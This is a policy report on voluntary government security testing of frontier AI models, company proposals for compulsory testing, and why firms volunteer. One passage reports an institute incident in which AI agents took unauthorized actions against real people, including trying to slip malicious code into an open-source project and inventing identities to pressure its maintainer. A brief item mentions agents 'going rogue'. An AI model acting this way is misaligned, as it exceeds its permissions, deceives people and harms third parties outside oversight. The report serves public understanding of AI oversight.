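# Voluntary government testing of AI models: why companies take part and how it shapes later rules

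## What is voluntary government testing of AI models, and who takes part?

In voluntary government testing of AI models, a company lets a government body examine one of its models for serious security risks, often before the public can use it, although no law requires the company to do so. The testing covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are built by a few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The testing is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, in the United States and by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain.

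Both countries began this testing without legislation. Some US states and the European Union have since adopted binding rules on frontier models, and bills are before Congress. Parts of those rules cover things that companies had earlier agreed to do voluntarily, so the terms of those agreements, and the gaps in them, are relevant to the rules that followed.

### What a test looks for

A security evaluation tests whether a model could act dangerously itself or help someone do serious harm, such as by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. In some of its cyberattack tests, for example, UK AISI gives models separate tasks of rising difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 48.6% for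 Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

Other tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a long attack on its own. One range imitates a 32-step break-in at a company. GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, and only Mythos Preview had done so before. GPT-5.5 failed on a second range, a simulated industrial control system, which no model had completed at that point. The institute cautions that the ranges lack some of the defences of real networks, and that ordinary users may not get the model in the form the institute tested.

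### How an evaluation proceeds

An evaluation is based on an agreement between one company and one testing body. The first two American agreements were memoranda of understanding that gave the government a way to access each company's major new models before and after release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, announced them in August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

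The company then gives the testers access to an unreleased model. Commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and they have separate filters, called classifiers, that block such requests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explained in May 2026 that developers often give CAISI versions with these safeguards reduced or removed. Testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses, and a criminal who later found a way around the refusal could use those hidden abilities.

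Some of the testing that follows takes place on classified systems. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. NIST did not explain why classified settings are needed, but the likely reason is that a realistic test of weapons knowledge requires material that officials cannot show to a company.

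The testers give their results to the developer. In 2024 the American institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 NIST still described any resulting changes to products as voluntary. The company decides whether to fix the problems the testers found, when to release the model, and whether to include the findings in its system card, the document that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

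UK AISI works in much the same way. It can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, and in its range exercises it has also given models open access to the internet, as a human attacker would have. In August 2026 UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of one of these exercises, AI agents (models working on their own through many steps) took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, but it conceded that it had left internet access open without monitoring the runs as they happened.

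### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. Both companies had already accepted the voluntary safety commitments that the White House began collecting in 2023. FedScoop observed at the time that the agreements went further than those commitments because they allowed officials to review the companies' models.

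The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" from its title. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the successor as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI then renegotiated the two existing agreements in line with what MeriTalk, a government technology news site, called Trump administration priorities. NIST attributed the changes to directives from the Commerce Secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI policy programme, but did not list the clauses that had changed.

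The two announcements differ in emphasis. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety risks, methods to reduce them, and feedback given jointly with the UK institute. In 2026 it wrote about national security, classified testing and international competition in AI, without using the word "safety" or mentioning the UK institute. It is harder to tell how much the obligations changed. Microsoft still seemed to interpret its agreement broadly. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, on work covering "large-scale public safety risks" as well as national security.

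Microsoft was one of three companies to sign in May 2026, along with Google DeepMind and xAI. CAISI announced the agreements on May 5 and said it had done more than 40 evaluations so far, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That total appears to include evaluations of models already on the market, and NIST gave no breakdown by company, model or date, so the number done before a public release could be much lower.

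Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its page about the three agreements from its website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

The testing body has also had an unsettled year. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, part of it a loan from a government technology fund. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July, PYMNTS reported in *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of the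 documents about its work date from when it was called CAISI. That month Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November an Associated Press story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), described a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office.

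### The British institute

UK AISI tests many of the same American models and also lacks regulatory powers. It is much larger than CAISI, with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. It also works closely with other parts of the British government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

The two institutes signed a partnership in April 2024 that, as MeriTalk reported, let them start testing models together immediately. FedScoop reported that the aim was a common approach to testing. The memorandum between them still stands, but their publicly visible output has diverged. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that the British institute was better at the job. That inference is reasonable but uncertain,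 because CAISI's feedback can stay private and some of its work is classified, so outsiders can check less of what it contributes.

### Companies without an agreement

In June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models with the US government, according to a New York Times report summarised in Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Officials had been pressing the company by email. Meta told Reuters it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon.

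Meta's position has since shifted. On August 4 it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and others at a White House meeting about a new framework for reviewing frontier models, and the companies present agreed to it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The administration had still not released the text a month later, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Agreeing to the framework is different from signing a testing agreement with CAISI, and it remains unclear whether Meta ever signed one.

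Chinese developers do not take part in these arrangements, but American testers can still evaluate some of their models. DeepSeek, for example, releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. A government needs a company's cooperation mainly to test models that are closed or unreleased, and the agreements give it no other way to access those models.

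### What "voluntary" means, and what the agreements lack

A testing scheme is legally voluntary if a company may decline to join or may leave without breaking the law. Meta was in that position in June 2026. A company with that freedom can still be under considerable pressure to take part. That month, while officials were writing to Meta, the US government also ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Any developer deciding whether to sign would have known that the government had other ways to act against AI companies.

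The agreements create no enforceable duty to submit a model. A company could sign and still withhold a particular system, or submit it too late for much testing, and it would face embarrassment rather than a legal penalty. The agreements also give CAISI no power to block a release. Transformer pointed out that no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI's staff. Congress has not written CAISI's role into law.

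The other gap is in publication, and it has widened on the American side. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put that month's executive order on AI security into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited Wall Street Journal reporting. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and asked that CAISI publish its work as far as possible. However, the published findings he singled out, which predate the pause, were about models from DeepSeek, a foreign competitor. UK AISI has published more about American models, including its GPT-5.5 scores and its incident report.

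### Judging strictness and influence

Six features determine whether a later rule is stricter than these agreements, and a rule can change one of them without changing the others.

| Feature | Weaker form | Stricter form |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that choose to join | Every developer above a set threshold |
| What the rule requires | A published plan, or a promise to share information | Submission of the model, and repair of what testers find |
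| Who tests | The developer | An independent evaluator, public or private |
| Whether release can be blocked | The developer alone decides | An authority can delay or forbid release |
| Penalties | None beyond bad publicity | Fines, or loss of access to the market |
| What is published | Nothing, or a summary by the developer | Full results, including unfavourable ones |

The CAISI agreements are near the weaker end on coverage, blocking, penalties and publication. They are fairly strong on who does the testing, because government specialists examine the model themselves, often with its safeguards off. A statute could apply to every large developer, carry heavy fines and still leave all the testing to the companies. It would be stricter than the agreements in most respects but weaker on who does the testing, which many people would consider central. So calling a rule "strong" or "weak" means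 little without specifying the feature.

Independence is also more complicated than the table shows. An independent evaluator is neither the model's developer nor financially dependent on it, and CAISI meets that standard. But CAISI could still be subject to political direction, and reports from October and November 2026 about its officials and the White House raise this concern.

It is harder to show that companies influenced a rule than to show that the rule is strict. Companies comment on so many AI rules that a rule will almost inevitably resemble some of what a company wanted. Showing that industry shaped a rule requires a documented request, such as a letter or a consultation response, and a later change in the text that matches it. It also requires ruling out better explanations, such as a governor's objections, a budget limit, or the same demand from a group with opposite interests.

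Neither the renegotiation of the 2024 American memoranda nor the pause in CAISI's publications counts as industry influence under this test, on the present evidence. NIST traced the renegotiation to the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan and mentioned no request from Anthropic or OpenAI. Developers may well prefer that the government keep their results private, but that doesn't show they asked for the pause, and the reported reason for it was the new executive order.

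Such a strict test will miss some real influence. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the August framework. Those companies plausibly influenced the text, but this remains unproven without a record of what they asked for or successive drafts to compare.

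## What do AI companies say government testing should look like?

In June 2026, eight days apart, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed plans for a federal law on frontier models. Both plans would require outside testing of the most capable models, but the companies disagree about who should do the testing and whether anyone should be able to stop a release after a bad result. Because the plans record what the companies asked for, they can help show whether industry shaped a later rule.

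### OpenAI: compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for Congress dated June 2, chiefly proposes a compulsory version of the work CAISI already does by agreement. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI for evaluation before public release, starting once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains in the product customers would use. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release.

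The developer would keep that decision. It would have to publish the findings and its response to them, which the current agreements do not require. Congress would also set a deadline for CAISI, though OpenAI did not specify its length. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Testing a model before release reveals little about what happens inside the company until then, so OpenAI proposed two further checks. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks and the law. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also conduct periodic technical reviews of powerful models that a company uses only internally, the security of its models' trained parameters, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed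 up the development of their own successors. OpenAI also proposed making CAISI permanent by statute and giving it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers.

The blueprint also proposes barring federal agencies from running frontier systems that have not undergone "a recognized safety evaluation", and from buying products built on unevaluated models for sensitive work. This would give developers a commercial reason to submit to testing. But OpenAI did not say that CAISI must do the evaluation or that a model must pass it, so the rule would not give CAISI control over access to federal contracts.

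With the federal framework in place, Congress would preempt, or override, state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States would still legislate on subjects such as the protection of young people and environmental policy. OpenAI calls this route "reverse federalism", in which states first converge on similar laws and Congress then adopts the common core nationwide.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington the same week. He planned to argue against requiring government approval for new models and to ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing, according to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* interpreted the visit as an attempt to keep testing voluntary, as it is under the executive order that President Trump had just signed. That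 interpretation is hard to reconcile with the blueprint, in which OpenAI asks for a compulsory evaluation. Altman objected to mandatory approval, which a company can oppose while still accepting mandatory testing.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on July 15, that federal experts should lead testing. He said they have classified systems and specialist knowledge that no state can match, and that states should not run highly technical reviews or make national security decisions for the whole country. He also noted that officials were already testing models before the administration had finished its testing framework, and he asked for a consistent, repeatable process.

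Two weeks later, on July 29, Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that Altman now backed legislation to slow AI development. It dated the shift to an incident in which two OpenAI agents went rogue. The item is a few lines long and doesn't quote Altman, so it is weak evidence of what kind of law he had in mind. In early September he still spoke warmly of the voluntary process. The administration had reviewed Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model and the first that the company rated "critical" for cyber capability. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said taking part was optional and added, "But we of course did it."

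OpenAI's fullest later statement was *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on September 9. Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and urged Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned. OpenAI's June blueprint had already included compulsory evaluation, but the company was now willing to accept more to get a law. Lehane announced support for several California bills, conceded that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. One of the bills sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. OpenAI still preferred such assessments to happen at federal level, but its position had shifted since July, when it was warning states against technical reviews altogether.

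Lehane also wanted developers to have a duty to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent, and governments to agree on "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. He did not name an authority to enforce those bars. For the design of a federal law, he referred readers back to the blueprint, in which CAISI cannot block anything, and he committed only OpenAI itself to stopping unsafe work. OpenAI expressed much more urgency in September than in June, but there is no documented change in its position on a government veto.

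### Anthropic: from a few mandated tests to a power to block

Anthropic supported mandatory testing earlier but more tentatively. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024), the company predicted that some form of outside testing would eventually be legally required before models were widely released. It considered its own safety framework insufficient because Anthropic, a single private company, both wrote the rules and judged the results.

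The testing would have two stages. Companies would first run fast automated tests, tuned to raise too many alarms rather than too few. Any model that triggered an alarm would then get a slower examination, probably by human experts. Private firms, universities and governments would each do some of this work. Government bodies would run a fairly small number of legally required tests, mainly on national security, where the relevant knowledge is often classified.

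Anthropic wanted that list kept short and asked for a "minimal viable policy". It argued that regulations are hard to remove once passed, and that a long list would burden small companies and raise the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to control. If a test found a dangerous ability, Anthropic expected to inform the government and either remove the ability from the public version of the model or limit it to customers whose identities the company had checked. It proposed no authority that could compel a company to take these steps.

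In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a national transparency standard and opposed a Senate proposal to bar states from passing AI laws for ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. A year later, Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. The company announced this position on June 10, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US to require safety tests for most capable AI models* (2026).

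Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply to developers that meet two conditions. The developer must build models that take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train. It must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The second condition protects small companies, but it would also exempt a start-up that trained a very powerful model until its revenue or spending passed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may need less computing in future, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

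The plan covers four categories of risk. Biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of control over AI systems are direct risks. The plan includes the fourth, automated research and development, because it could speed up or amplify the others.

Developers would test their own models for all four risks, publish the results, and issue a report on their overall risk at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models, and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's risk assessment. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets and national security information, but the developer could not otherwise restrict what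 the evaluator published.

Anthropic recognized that companies will look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. It also raised the possibility of licensing. Government testers have a smaller role in this plan than in OpenAI's, but Anthropic would build up government capacity so that an agency could "eventually supplement or even substitute for" the private evaluators.

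**How blocking would work.** Here the framework becomes a menu. Under the main option, an agency would look for any of four failures:

- the developer did not complete or publish the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model in use, even with its safeguards working.

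The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already on the market.

Anthropic also listed possible safeguards against abuse of these powers. The agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one, with a fast track or a temporary order available when catastrophe is imminent. It might be allowed to act only on the four listed failures, not on its own assessment of risk. It would have to treat developers with equivalent models alike, and a developer could ask a judge for quick review of any remedy.

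Legislators could combine these provisions in different ways, and the combination matters more than any single provision. If Congress adopted both the duty to sue and the ban on acting on the agency's own assessment, the agency could not use its own evidence that a model was dangerous to justify action, even if that evidence was good. It would have to either wait for the developer or the evaluator to report the danger or find a fault in the evaluation, and then persuade a court.

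Anthropic's framework allows for a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which government can block or reverse deployments that fail their tests, but does not commit to one. Anthropic wrote that policymakers could begin with something lighter. Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint of the same title, described Anthropic's proposal simply as such a regime.

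Anthropic said Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law should displace state rules only on the specific functions it takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing or the licensing of evaluators, and courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states. Compliance with the federal rules would not shield a company from liability under state law.

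### What happened when Anthropic wrote its plan as a bill

The framework lists options but leaves open which ones the company would choose. Part of the answer came out in October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its terms were close to the cautious end of those options. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by petitioning a federal court. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

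The figures came from California law, which the June framework also drew on to define catastrophic risk. The imminence requirement is the more significant addition. The June framework would have let the government move faster if danger was imminent, whereas the draft would let a model be blocked only if danger was imminent. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would also decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

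The draft also weakened the requirements for evaluators. Licensing had been a possibility in June, but Hashim reported that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. A developer could also pay its evaluator directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This arrangement falls short of independence in the ordinary sense, because an evaluator with one large client has a reason to keep that client happy. Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

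Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as legislative text, and that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law. He promised to rewrite the preemption language and make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He was less specific about the power to block models. He thought a court should apply a meaningful standard because the power could be abused, but said "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

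Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI policy, rejected Cimino's comparison with emergency orders in workplace and chemical safety. He argued that some mistakes with frontier models may be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. They disagree about whether it is worse to wrongly block a model, which costs a company weeks of revenue and may give officials a way to hurt firms they dislike, or to wrongly release one, which might do damage that no later ruling can repair. Anthropic had recognised both dangers in June, but in its draft it guarded much more carefully against wrongful blocks.

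An account of separate Senate talks points to the same preference. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report whose sources said Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power and pushed for public disclosure of risks. The sources are anonymous, but the account fits the leaked draft.

### The positions side by side

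| | Anthropic, March 2024 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Eventually, for a small set of tests | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Yes, within six months of enactment |
| Who tests | Developers first, then private firms, universities and governments | CAISI before release; certified private assessors periodically | Developers, plus at least one independent evaluator; perhaps government later |
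| Power to block | None proposed | None; CAISI only recommends | Yes, with a choice of mechanisms and limits |
| Who is covered | The largest, most computing-intensive systems; no figure | The most capable models; no figure | Developers above 10²⁵ training operations, with $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| Federal preemption | Not discussed | Yes, for laws on the same frontier safety risks | Only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and then narrowly |

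The two June plans also differ in timing. OpenAI would have government testers examine a model before its public release. Anthropic would have evaluators review a company's models and risk reports regularly, but it did not tie that review to each release, so a new model could be in use before any outsider had published an opinion on it. However, Anthropic's plan provides for a power to stop a model, which OpenAI's plan lacks. A legislator could combine the two plans by having government specialists test every frontier model before release and letting an authority act on what they find, but neither company has proposed this.

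Other developers' participation in voluntary testing does not show what law they would support. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI could keep their agreements with CAISI, and Meta could sign one, while lobbying against legislation. In her comments on Microsoft's agreement, Natasha Crampton discussed the risks the testing would cover but not whether it should be compulsory.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a policy paper in July 2026. Lehane called its ideas thoughtful in a passage on international standards, but a rival's praise doesn't show whether Hassabis supports compulsory tests or a veto. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke more about attitudes to AI than about rules. At a meeting of G20 ministers in September, he warned against fear-driven messages about AI and said the worst outcome was to be left behind, Axios reported. That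 suggests little enthusiasm for heavy regulation, though he could still favour testing a few models.

Both plans are hard to apply to open-weight models. Lehane wanted to keep frontier safety rules from becoming a policy on open weights "by another name", and argued that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. Anthropic had proposed in 2024 that open and closed models face the same tests, while admitting that it was "not an impartial actor" because it mainly sells closed ones. Equal testing before release is feasible, but oversight of open models is harder afterwards, so a power to block them is much more useful before release. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot see how they use it or withdraw it. Khan pointed out that OpenAI's incident-reporting rule has this gap, and Anthropic's proposed limits on models already in use would have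 the same problem.

### Could OpenAI's plan be built as written?

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, examined what it would take to implement each provision of OpenAI's blueprint. Her main objection is that Congress could enact preemption straight away, while the compulsory evaluations, audits and purchasing rule depend on test methods, definitions and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to develop. If preemption came first, state laws such as California's SB 53, which is already in force, would lose their effect before the federal system was ready to replace them.

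OpenAI asks for preemption only with the federal framework "in place", which offers some protection. But a framework can be in place on paper long before CAISI can test every new frontier model, and the blueprint postpones compulsory testing until the centre is ready. Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption until those evaluations have begun.

A second problem is that the model can be released anyway if CAISI misses the deadline, so the requirement is weakest when the centre is busiest. Khan estimated that a House draft from the same week implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, several times the roughly $15 million CAISI had in 2026. She thought even that might be tight, because the main costs are classified facilities and experts whom AI companies can pay far more. She suggested that a missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission to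 release the model. But an underfunded agency could then hold up a release through no fault of the developer. A short extension with a firm end date would limit the delay and still give the testers a chance to finish.

CAISI would have to measure some things that have no accepted measure. Khan singled out recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and noted that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. As a warning, she cited the law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022, which four years later still had no settled definition of an incident that a company must report.

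Khan was also sceptical of building an industry of private assessors. Such systems make sense when there are too many products for officials to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could start the work sooner and would not depend on the companies for fees. She accepted that a mixture of government and private assessors might become necessary as model versions and internal uses multiply. The same doubt applies more strongly to Anthropic, which conceded that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist" but still wanted evaluators at work within six months of enactment.

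OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods for measuring recursive self-improvement with AI developers, partly from measurements the developers supply. Some company involvement is unavoidable because most of the expertise is inside the companies. But a benchmark determines what counts as dangerous, so companies that help design it could weaken a strict law without any change to the statute. To limit this risk, Khan proposed publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and leaving the final text to the public body.

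Other parts could start quickly. Developers already publish safety frameworks and reports that a statute could use as templates, and Congress has written whistleblower protections for other industries. The government already has the power to refuse to buy untested models, although it would first have to decide which evaluations to recognise. The publication requirement would need one change, because under the blueprint a company chooses what to redact from its own report. Khan proposed that the company file an unredacted copy with a regulator, which could check what was missing.

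The largest objection is that the evaluator cannot withhold permission, and more money and better definitions would not change that. Khan likened the arrangement to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement", a red team being a group that attacks a system to find its faults. Publicity and liability may discipline a company well enough for most harms, but they come too late for the worst ones, such as a biological attack, which a lawsuit cannot undo.

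OpenAI left out the veto on purpose, and some outside observers agreed with that choice. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the policy analyst Dean Ball considered the plan reasonable because a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests is unlikely to turn into a licensing authority. Mowshowitz doubted that the missing veto would matter much in an emergency. If a test result were alarming enough, he argued, the national security agencies would step in whatever the statute said, and the large developers would cooperate. That may be true of an extreme result, but it is much less reassuring when the result is ambiguous, because OpenAI's plan lets the company decide even if CAISI's testers are worried and the company is not.

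## Why would a company volunteer to be tested?

When a company submits a model to government testers, its engineers have to support the testing, outsiders get access to an unreleased product, and a bad result could delay the launch. Companies rarely explain in full why they accept this, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. Better evidence comes from what they asked for in return and how they behaved when they did not get it.

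### Forestalling a law

The most developed explanation comes from economists who studied pollution. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) models a bargain between a regulator and a polluter who both know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. In their model, when there is only one company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and the company will generally agree to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely. They also wrote a widely cited article on the subject, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

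*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that a company can deter people from campaigning for a law by giving them part of what they want. Campaigning takes time and money, so the rest may not be worth fighting for. In data on toxic chemicals, companies cut their releases when membership of conservation groups, a proxy for the threat of regulation, rose.

A stripped-down version of this reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance of a law if the company does not volunteer, and *L* what that law would cost it. Volunteering costs *c*, and changes the chance of a law to *q* and the law's cost to *L'*. The company volunteers when

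*c + qL' < pL*

The table applies this to invented numbers, in any unit of money.

| What happens | Cost of the scheme | Chance of a law | Cost of the law | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company does not volunteer | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| It volunteers, and a law becomes less likely and milder | 15 | 0.3 | 80 | 39 |
| It volunteers, and a law becomes milder but more likely | 15 | 0.6 | 80 | 63 |
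| It volunteers, and a law stays as likely but becomes much milder | 15 | 0.5 | 60 | 45 |
| It stays out, but its rivals' volunteering makes a law less likely and milder | 0 | 0.3 | 80 | 24 |

A company will volunteer if it expects this to lower its total cost from 50 to 39, and decline if it expects the cost to rise to 63. A rise is realistic for AI because testing can uncover an alarming ability that persuades legislators to act, and it gives them a trained agency and a ready-made procedure to write into a statute. With these costs, volunteering is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a law rises above about 0.44.

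The last row shows a weakness in voluntary schemes. If a scheme wards off a law, every company in the industry benefits, including those that contributed nothing. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride can make an agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that some companies still have a reason to take part. Meta had no testing agreement in June 2026, which looks like free-riding, though the company said it hoped to sign one.

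Companies can also lobby to make a law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats the chance of a law as partly a result of lobbying. Suppose lobbying cut *p* from 0.5 to 0.2 in the example. The expected cost of doing nothing would then be only 20, and volunteering at a cost of 15 would be worthwhile only if it brought the expected cost of a law below 5. Successful lobbying can therefore give a company less reason to volunteer.

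It is hard to document whether AI companies volunteer to forestall a law, because a company with that motive would have little reason to say so. Not every voluntary scheme needs a threat of regulation behind it, either. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied American climate programmes that the government launched after its proposed energy tax failed in Congress. Officials at the environmental agency told Lyon and Maxwell that the agency typically used such programmes where it had no legal authority to compel anyone, and none mentioned a regulatory threat as important. CAISI also has no legal authority to compel anyone.

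### OpenAI's offer of March 2025

OpenAI's response to a White House request for ideas on the AI Action Plan is the clearest record of a company offering cooperation in exchange for lighter regulation. In the submission, dated March 13, 2025, Lehane (2025) proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between the federal government and AI companies. The government would learn about the companies' models and get access to them where appropriate, and in return the companies would get relief from state regulation. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already introduced that year.

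The Commerce Department would oversee the framework, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and give companies a single point of contact with the security agencies. Federal agencies would set up testing facilities on their own secure premises. Companies large and small could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and those that did would receive:

- classified intelligence about threats to their models and from them;
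- strong protection for any information they shared;
- "glide paths" to government contracts, including national security work;
- protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models.

Lehane cited California's SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, as an example of the rules he had in mind. According to Insurance Journal, he said more bluntly in an interview that part of the incentive ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". He acknowledged in a footnote to the submission that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the White House could not grant it alone.

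When a voluntary scheme prevents a law, companies that didn't take part benefit too. Under Lehane's proposal, however, only participating companies would get the liability protections, and a developer that refused to share its models would still face the state rules. Every company would therefore have its own reason to join, even if it expected its rivals to join anyway.

In August 2025 OpenAI tried a similar approach in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom of California. It asked the state to accept a federal or European commitment as compliance with the state's own requirements for frontier developers (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's post about the letter, either an agreement with CAISI or signing the EU's code of practice would count. OpenAI had already done both, so if the state had agreed, the company would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

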